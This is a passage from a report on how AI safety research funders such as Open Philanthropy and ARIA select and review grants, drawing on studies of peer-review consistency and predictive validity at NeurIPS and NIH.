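Sempere kept his other assessments private because a bad public review could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk, and because some of his guesses might be wrong. He showed them to some of the fund's managers, some of whom found them at least somewhat useful. Keeping them private was considerate towards grantees, many of whom were individuals, but it means outsiders can check only two of the 23 ratings.

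He noticed that people who had already done similar work seemed to do significantly better. A fund that acted on this would probably have fewer failures, but would favour people who could afford to work unpaid first. He could not compare grantees with rejected applicants, so his results don't show whether the managers chose well. He was surprised that neither the fund nor one of its large donors had already done a similar review.

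### Open Philanthropy's 2025 call

Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered about $40 million over five months, with more available if enough good applications arrived. It listed 21 research areas, which the funder had chosen "in consultation with our technical advisors". The funder favoured eight of them, including tests of whether an AI fakes good behaviour during training, and set a higher bar for three others.

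Applicants went through these steps:

1. They sent an expression of interest of 300 words. Open Philanthropy aimed to answer within two weeks.
2. If it was interested, it asked for more about the research plan, organisation, timetable and budget.
3. For a small grant, staff expected to need only this information and a short video call. For a larger one, they wanted to discuss their main doubts with the applicant.
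4. They aimed to decide within about two months of receiving the full proposal.

Grants would normally be between $50,000 and $5 million. According to its *Request for Proposals* (2025), Open Philanthropy told some applicants to "revise and resubmit" and kept the form open for three months after the April deadline so that they could. It warned that replies would be slower after the deadline because most of its staff had moved on to later stages of the work.

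Staff judged applications as they came in, so they could not compare them all before making the first decisions. That matters less for a funder with a flexible budget, because an early grant doesn't necessarily take money from a better proposal that arrives later. But staff still needed a consistent standard for what to fund. The call doesn't describe any scoring by outside reviewers, which would have helped to check that standard.

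Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and was not a ranking of the most important research. Favoring familiar areas is sensible when staff have to judge hundreds of technical details themselves, but it can also shift the field's priorities toward what those staff know, because researchers who want grants will tend to choose subjects the evaluators already understand.

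The three areas with a higher bar were conceptual work on AI risk, AI designs that would be easier to understand, and entirely new plans for aligning superintelligent systems. Much of MIRI's research would have fitted best in one of these. Open Philanthropy still wanted some theory, including work on why AI systems generalise well or badly. In a footnote, it acknowledged that basic research often takes years or decades to become useful, but thought such work could still matter if AI progress slowed or if AI assistants could finish the research faster.

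The funder described the call as partly an experiment to find out how much demand there was for funding. The applications could be used to measure demand but not the quality of the resulting research, and the call included no plan for an outside evaluation of that research.

The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, still does much of its own technical assessment. *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a MATS listing for prospective trainees, gives some idea of how it uses outsiders. Trainees work with grantmakers such as Jake Mendel, previously a research scientist at Apollo Research. The trainees help process proposals, interview outside experts about possible new grant areas, and gather opinions from many people before drafting part of a future call for proposals. Outsiders can therefore influence what Coefficient Giving asks for, but readers of the finished call won't see where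 those outsiders disagreed with the staff.

### ARIA's agenda for provable safety

At ARIA, a British public agency, a programme director writes the agenda and then leads the choice of projects. David Dalrymple, a software engineer, designed the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) argued that tests can reveal a dangerous system but can't show that one is safe, because users will try things the testers didn't. He wanted a mathematical guarantee that covers every plausible starting condition.

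For an AI that controls a power grid, his method would work roughly like this:

1. Engineers and AI tools build a mathematical model of the grid and everything relevant around it.
2. They write down a safety requirement. For example, the chance that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing must be below 1 in 10,000.
3. A powerful AI searches for a proof that the controller meets this requirement in the model.
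4. A small program, simple enough for people to verify, checks the proof.

People don't have to trust the AI that found the proof, since a mistake would fail the last step, but they do have to trust the model of the grid. If the engineers forgot that ice can bring down power lines, the grid could fail in the first cold winter even if the proof is correct.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds made this objection in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He thought the method didn't solve the problem, because someone would still have to show that the model matched the real world. He would rather researchers worked directly on what could go wrong. Dalrymple planned for teams of people to audit the models, but auditors can check what a model contains much more easily than they can notice what it leaves out.

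*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by a defender of the approach, replies to several critics and describes this talk and Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* as the two most substantive recorded or written critiques. Open Philanthropy had paid for criticism of this kind in 2016, when it asked its advisers whether MIRI's mathematics would apply to real systems.

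ARIA invited public comment on the thesis after publishing it in February 2024, and Dalrymple listed the changes that followed. He moved the first call for practical applications from last to second, so that people who knew those applications could influence the tools. He also broadened the mathematical methods he would accept and decided to fund the machine learning work as a single large project. These changes affected how the programme would work but not its central idea. His summary doesn't mention any suggestions he turned down, so readers can't tell whether anyone challenged that idea or how he answered.

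### Reviewers who advise

The director also influences which applicants get funded. Under ARIA's (2024) programme rules, applicants first send a paper of up to three pages, which the director and at least one outsider assess. The director then reads the full proposals with at least three other experts, two of them from outside ARIA. These experts score the proposals and discuss them with the director, but none can reject or advance an application. The director recommends a set of projects, defends it at an internal meeting, and needs the chief executive's approval.

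A director who has a conflict of interest in a decision must stay out of it. Another director handles the proposal, and the conflicted director can't see its confidential details.

ARIA lets directors overrule reviewers because it wants a set of projects that work together. Three excellent proposals for the same tool may be less useful than one excellent proposal and two fairly good ones for the parts that connect to it. A director who knows the whole programme can judge this better than a specialist who reads a few applications. But directors have to justify their choices only within ARIA, so outsiders can't tell how often they overrule the experts or whether the overruled experts were right.

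ARIA adapted the procedure for the machine learning project. The director and one technical colleague could reject a weak proposal before the full review if they both agreed. The first stage, which mostly paid teams to prepare for the final stage, required three technical reviewers besides the director. The final stage was for an £18 million award but required only two.

### The cancelled £18 million award

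ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), published on 25 June, invited bids to create a nonprofit that would spend this £18 million. Applicants had until 1 October to submit a bid of 30 to 50 pages, with evidence that other funders would contribute at least £3.6 million if they won. ARIA had already paid a few teams to develop proposals, but anyone could apply.

ARIA then dropped the award. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published on 28 November 2025, Dalrymple said the last four or five leading AI models had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the abilities the new team was supposed to develop would soon arrive anyway. He told two colleagues he would probably choose none of the applicants, and ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple agreed, and the chief executive approved the idea in a call.

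This was a quick and fairly brave decision for a funder that had just asked people to write 50-page proposals. If Dalrymple's forecast was right, it kept ARIA from spending £18 million on work that AI companies would soon have made unnecessary. Outside reviewers would have been less useful here, because ARIA asked them only about the technical parts of proposals, and even a technically excellent proposal may not be worth funding if someone else is about to do the work.

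But ARIA had asked applicants to predict how their results would improve over two years, both through their own work and through general progress in AI. Their answers could have shown whether several well-informed teams shared Dalrymple's view, or whether one had found something that AI companies were likely to neglect. In the interview, Dalrymple doesn't mention using these answers or consulting the outside reviewers. The people he describes consulting all worked for ARIA, including Nora Ammann, the programme's technical specialist, who took part in the first conversation.

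Over the following months, ARIA also cancelled a second call, for uses in physical systems such as power grids, and turned towards cybersecurity. It had originally planned to demonstrate a safer way of using powerful AI than giving everyone access to a general chatbot. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI "might not be made openly available". Projects already under way could continue to their scheduled end.

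By May 2026, Ammann had succeeded Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple had become a technical adviser. In the revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann moved the £18 million into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Another reason she gave for the new direction was that countries had become less likely to agree in time to use powerful AI only behind safeguards like Dalrymple's. She now hoped to make society more resilient, starting with software that attackers can't easily break.

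Neither reason shows that the programme's mathematical critics were right. But the new focus makes Hatfield-Dodds's objection easier to answer, because a program's code already describes much of what it does precisely, while someone has to build a model of a power grid from scratch. Ammann pointed to an earlier American programme whose verified software, used in systems including a helicopter, withstood sustained attempts to break it.

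ARIA's decision-makers have much in common. Kathleen Fisher, who led the same programme, became ARIA's chief executive and so has the final say on projects. She is unusually well qualified to judge them but also likely to be sympathetic to the approach.

ARIA's 2026 call, open until 1 July, offered funding to teams that would build and verify secure components and to teams that would test such work by attacking it. If an attacking team breaks a component that someone has proved secure, it will be clear that the proof missed something, whatever ARIA's staff thought of the original proposal.

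### What staff gain and what they miss

Staff usually decide faster than a panel does. Open Philanthropy aimed to decide within about two months of receiving a full proposal, and the Long-Term Future Fund made its 2019 grants within weeks of a surprise donation. The Alignment Project, by contrast, announced its winners about five months after applications closed. Delay can be harmful in this field because a good proposal may be out of date within a year.

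Staff can also ask applicants about what a proposal leaves out. The 2016 reviewers of MIRI's papers sometimes misunderstood the authors' aims, whereas a staff member who is unsure can phone the applicant. Staff who follow a project for years can also use what they learn in the next decision. Ammann had worked on Safeguarded AI since before it began, so ARIA lost little knowledge when the programme's director stepped down.

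Keeping the same staff is only valuable if they learn what happened to their grants, though, and it can preserve mistakes as well as knowledge. People who have worked together on an agenda for years may stop noticing the assumptions they share, which is harder to correct when they also decide which outsiders to consult and when.

Suppose staff assess 100 proposals, feel confident about 80 and ask outsiders about the other 20. If they are wrong about 10% of the first group and 40% of the second (both figures are invented), they make eight mistakes in each group. Even perfect advice would correct only half of the 16 mistakes, because outsiders would not see the proposals behind the other eight. A funder could check for mistakes its staff made confidently by also sending outsiders a random sample of the decisions staff felt sure about, without revealing what they had decided.

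None of the three funders' published procedures includes such a test. Published reasons are a partial substitute because critics can respond to them, and some readers of the Long-Term Future Fund's early explanations fiercely attacked its choices in the comments. But those explanations were written mostly by each grant's strongest supporter, whereas readers of Open Philanthropy's 2016 account of MIRI could compare the grant with nine reviews by people who had no reason to defend it.

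## What studies show about expert reviewers' agreement and foresight

None of the funders described so far has reported giving the same proposals to a second panel to see whether it would choose differently. The organisers of a large machine learning conference have done this twice with papers, and other researchers have run similar experiments with medical grants. Studies have also tested reviewers' foresight by checking years later whether the work with better scores had turned out better.

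### Two committees for the same papers

NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, accepts about a quarter of the papers it receives. In 2014 its programme chairs sent a random tenth of the submissions to two committees that worked independently. The chairs, Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, gave the results for the 166 papers that completed both reviews:

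| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26%. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would have disagreed on 37.5%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, but so few papers were accepted that the true figure could be anywhere from about 40% to just over 60%.

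The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment with 882 papers, without telling the reviewers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the two committees disagreed about 23% of the papers, compared with 35% expected by chance. Again, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Submissions had grown more than fivefold since 2014, but the decisions had not become noticeably more arbitrary. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimated the noise in reviews at another machine learning conference, ICLR, from 2017 to 2025, and its simulation of two three-person committees produced about the same disagreement as the 2021 experiment.

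Many of the disagreements were mild. When the chairs asked senior reviewers about the papers that had split the committees, in 48% of the answers they said the paper was borderline and could have gone either way. In another 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. In some cases only one committee had noticed a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof. Similarly, in 2016 only one of MIRI's published reviewers found the gaps in Lemma 7.

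In a survey at the same conference, co-authors who ranked their joint papers disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time, so carelessness can't explain all of the disagreement among reviewers.

The committees agreed least about which papers were best. One chose 29 papers for talks and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. In choosing this top 3% or so, the committees disagreed only 8% less often than chance would predict, compared with 35% less often for ordinary acceptances. The Alignment Project funded about 7% of its applicants, so a second set of reviewers might well have produced a very different list. The comparison is rough, because AISI judged plans rather than finished papers.

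### Reviewers of grant proposals

In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) imitated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of medical research, with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. They found no agreement among the reviewers about the quality of the applications. The outcome of a review seemed to depend more on who read the application than on what was in it.

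*Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) found that discussion made reviewers agree more with their own panel but not with other panels. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08 before they met. After discussion, agreement within each panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05, slightly worse than chance. Any agreement that Open Philanthropy's staff and advisers reached at their day-long meeting in 2016 would likewise be weak evidence that a different group would have agreed with them.

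The experiment was a hard test because NIH had eventually funded all of the applications. According to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*, NIH had funded one batch immediately and the other only after revision, so reviewers had to separate excellent applications from good ones. But agreement was also low in another experiment, which involved 412 scientists and 48 NIH applications, half of which NIH had not funded.

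Reviewers for other funders have agreed more. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites agreement of 0.18 to 0.37 in nine programmes at the National Science Foundation and 0.38 to 0.55 at the Austrian Science Fund, on a different scale whose maximum is also 1. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found high agreement about proposals to a large European Union research scheme. These studies used different measures and procedures, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a complete lack of agreement is unusual.

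Reviewers agree more often about weak proposals than about strong ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether a proposal deserved money 81–82% of the time for poorer applications, but only 33–35% of the time for the top ones. Pairs with more expertise agreed no more often. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) examined 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders for the effects of factors including reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to one another. Most of the effects were small. A funder therefore probably can't remove much of the disagreement by choosing a different kind of reviewer, but it can use more reviewers.

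### Averaging two reviews or eight

Cortes and Lawrence divided each score at the 2014 conference into three parts: reviewers' shared opinion of the paper, how generous the individual reviewer was with all papers, and that reviewer's own opinion of this paper. After they removed the differences in generosity, the shared opinion had a variance of 1.28 and the individual opinion a variance of 1.27, on a ten-point scale. About half of the remaining variation in scores came from reviewers' individual opinions.

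Averaging reduces this half. If reviewers form their opinions independently, the average of n reviews has an error variance of 1.27/n. Suppose that a very large group of reviewers would give one proposal a 6 and another a 5, but the funder can afford only a few reviews of each:

| Reviews per proposal | Typical error of the average | Chance that the worse proposal scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 points | 27% |
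| 2 | 0.80 points | 19% |
| 8 | 0.40 points | 4% |

With two reviews, each average has an error variance of 0.635, so the difference between the averages has a variance of 1.27 and a standard deviation of 1.13. The true gap of one point is 0.89 standard deviations, and normally distributed error would reverse the order 19% of the time. With eight reviews, the gap is 1.77 standard deviations, and error would reverse the order 4% of the time.

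An advisory group had recommended that NIH use at least four reviewers per application. In *Sample Size and Precision in NIH Peer Review*, Kaplan, Lacetera and Kaplan (2008) calculated that NIH would need substantially more to get the precision it expected. Open Philanthropy had eight external reviewers in 2016, but no more than two of them read any one paper.

Averaging eight reviewers' scores helps less if the reviewers influence each other. By the same formula, the average scores from two three-person committees should have correlated at about 0.75, or 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27/3), but the actual correlation in 2014 was 0.55. One likely reason is that reviewers on the same committee talked to each other, so some of their agreement about a paper was specific to that committee. A funder that wants the full benefit of eight reviews should collect the scores before the reviewers meet, though averaging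 still can't remove a bias that all eight share.

### Do better scores predict better research?

Reviewers could agree perfectly and still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that both accept the papers with the longest lists of references. Some inconsistency can even be useful when reviewers make mistakes, because it stops them from rejecting the same kind of paper every time.

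The largest test of foresight is a 2015 study by two economists, Danielle Li and Leila Agha. They compared review panels' scores for 137,215 NIH grants from 1980 to 2008 with what the projects produced. Among grants that the same panel had judged in the same year, scores predicted results even after Li and Agha allowed for the applicants' earlier publications, grants and institutions. Grants scored about ten percentile points worse produced 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications, 14% fewer patents and 19% fewer papers among the most-cited 1%.

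But this helps little in choosing between two particular grants. The average grant led to 291 citations, so a 15% difference is about 44, while the standard deviation was 574. An effect of this size is easy to detect in more than 100,000 grants, but luck and other differences will usually hide it when comparing only two.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, keeping only the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20%. They concluded that the scores were poor at separating more productive projects from less productive ones. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* reports that the scores had some predictive value in the top 2% and almost none between 2% and 20%. Across all 102,740 grants, the scores would correctly order a randomly chosen pair of one more productive and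 one less productive grant about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. *Research Funding*, which argues for deciding some grants partly by lottery, adds that two earlier studies, one of more than 400 NIH grants and one of 1,492, had also found that scores predicted productivity poorly.

All of these studies are limited because they can only follow projects that received money. Reviewers might easily tell a terrible proposal from an excellent one, but the studies can't measure this if the terrible one is never funded. For example, suppose scores and later results are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.5 among all applicants. If the funder supports the 15% with the highest scores, the correlation among funded projects will be only about 0.25, because their scores are so similar. The same problem affects Sempere's check on the Long-Term Future Fund and Open Philanthropy's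 follow-up on the Future of Life Institute's grants.

Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, point out two further complications. The few projects funded despite a worse score aren't typical of proposals with that score, because someone had a reason to choose them. NIH also negotiates with applicants to fix problems that reviewers found, so the score may describe a worse plan than the one the researchers carried out. These objections are sound, although both authors worked at the NIH centre responsible for peer review and so had some interest in defending it.

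Li and Agha's results illustrate the first complication. About 1% of the grants had scores worse than the 50th percentile, and they produced more citations than their scores would suggest. NIH staff apparently recognised some good proposals that the panels had marked down. This slightly supports letting staff overrule reviewers, as ARIA does, but NIH staff did so very rarely and may have chosen only the clearest cases.

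The critics' result matters to a funder even if it underestimates what reviewers know. NIH usually has to set its funding cutoff somewhere between the top 10% and the top 20%, where the scores seem to contain the least information. Reviewers may be very useful for removing the worst half of the proposals but nearly useless for deciding which of the last few to fund.

Cortes and Lawrence traced 680 of the 1,264 papers rejected from the 2014 conference, many of which had appeared elsewhere. Among these, reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.22 with later citations (on a logarithmic scale). Among the accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. They concluded that reviewers were better at recognising poor papers than good ones. The most-cited rejected paper they found had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

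Reviewers also judged separately whether a paper might have a major impact. Among accepted papers, these judgments predicted citations slightly better, with a correlation of 0.16. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews was a stronger predictor, at 0.25, perhaps because clear papers make reviewers more confident and also attract more readers. If clarity has that much influence, a lack of it could have hurt MIRI's papers in 2016 whatever their mathematical value.

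### Ideas scored before and after the work

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), funded partly by Open Philanthropy, tested how well expert reviewers can judge a research idea before it is carried out. Each of 43 researchers carried out one idea that experts had already scored, assigned at random within topics the researcher knew. People had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. The researchers spent about 100 hours each and wrote short papers, which 58 experts reviewed without knowing where the ideas came from.

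| Source of the ideas | Overall score before the work | Overall score after | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.60 | 3.97 | 0.16 |
| AI | 5.38 | 3.41 | −0.09 |

Before the work was done, reviewers preferred the AI's ideas. Afterwards, they scored people's ideas slightly higher, though the difference could be due to chance. The correlations matter more to a funder than the comparison between people and AI, because they show that the ideas that looked best at the start were mostly not the ones that looked best at the end.

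This study avoids the problem with funded projects because the researchers carried out ideas chosen at random, not just the popular ones. But it covered only 19 ideas, so a measured correlation of 0.16 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6. The later reviewers must also have made errors, which would lower the correlation even if the first group had predicted perfectly. The ideas were all about new ways of prompting language models, and six concerned safety. Unlike funded researchers, the participants were not free to change a method that wasn't working.

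The written comments help explain the low correlations. Before the work was done, reviewers often praised an idea on the condition that it proved effective, and one said this was hard to predict. Afterwards, they could see whether it was effective, and they noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements that they had almost entirely overlooked in the plans. A funder could ask about comparisons and computing requirements at the proposal stage, or pay for a short pilot and then review the project again.

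Si and colleagues suggest training AI models on past results to predict which ideas will work. This could make reviews much cheaper, but *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites research from 2025 in which AI-written reviews focused too much on technical validity and considered novelty less than expert reviewers did. Newer models may do better. If they don't, AI would be better suited to the external reviewers' job in 2016, checking proofs, than to the internal reviewers' job of judging relevance. Eight reviews from the same model would also be a poor substitute for reviews by eight people, because the model would probably repeat its mistakes.

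### Applying the results to alignment research

The findings about agreement probably apply fairly well to alignment research, at least for technical quality. NeurIPS reviewers come from the same field as many reviewers of alignment papers, and the 2016 reviewers disagreed in similar ways, for instance about how hard *Asymptotic Convergence* would have been to produce. Reviewers may disagree much more about relevance. When Carlsmith's reviewers were asked about the size of the risk, their answers differed by a factor of millions, a range too wide for a ten-point scale to show.

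The findings about foresight are much harder to apply. Most come from studies that measure success by citations, which don't show whether research reduced risk. Research that MIRI kept private would have had almost no citations even if it had been excellent.

Li and Agha could also compare each grant with others that the same panel had judged in the same year. Agent Foundations had no close rivals to be compared with in 2016, and there are still only a few broad approaches to alignment. A funder could compare individual projects instead, but would need results from about 190 of them to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2 between scores and results. The Alignment Project has funded about 60, and the Future of Life Institute's first call funded 37.

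The results will also come late. Li and Agha counted papers published within five years of each grant, whereas the advisers' 2016 prediction about MIRI's mathematics covers 20 years. Until then, a funder can't tell how well its reviewers judge relevance, though it can test whether they agree. AISI could have sent a random 30 of its 101 full applications to a second panel and learned within weeks how much its choices depended on which reviewers it used.
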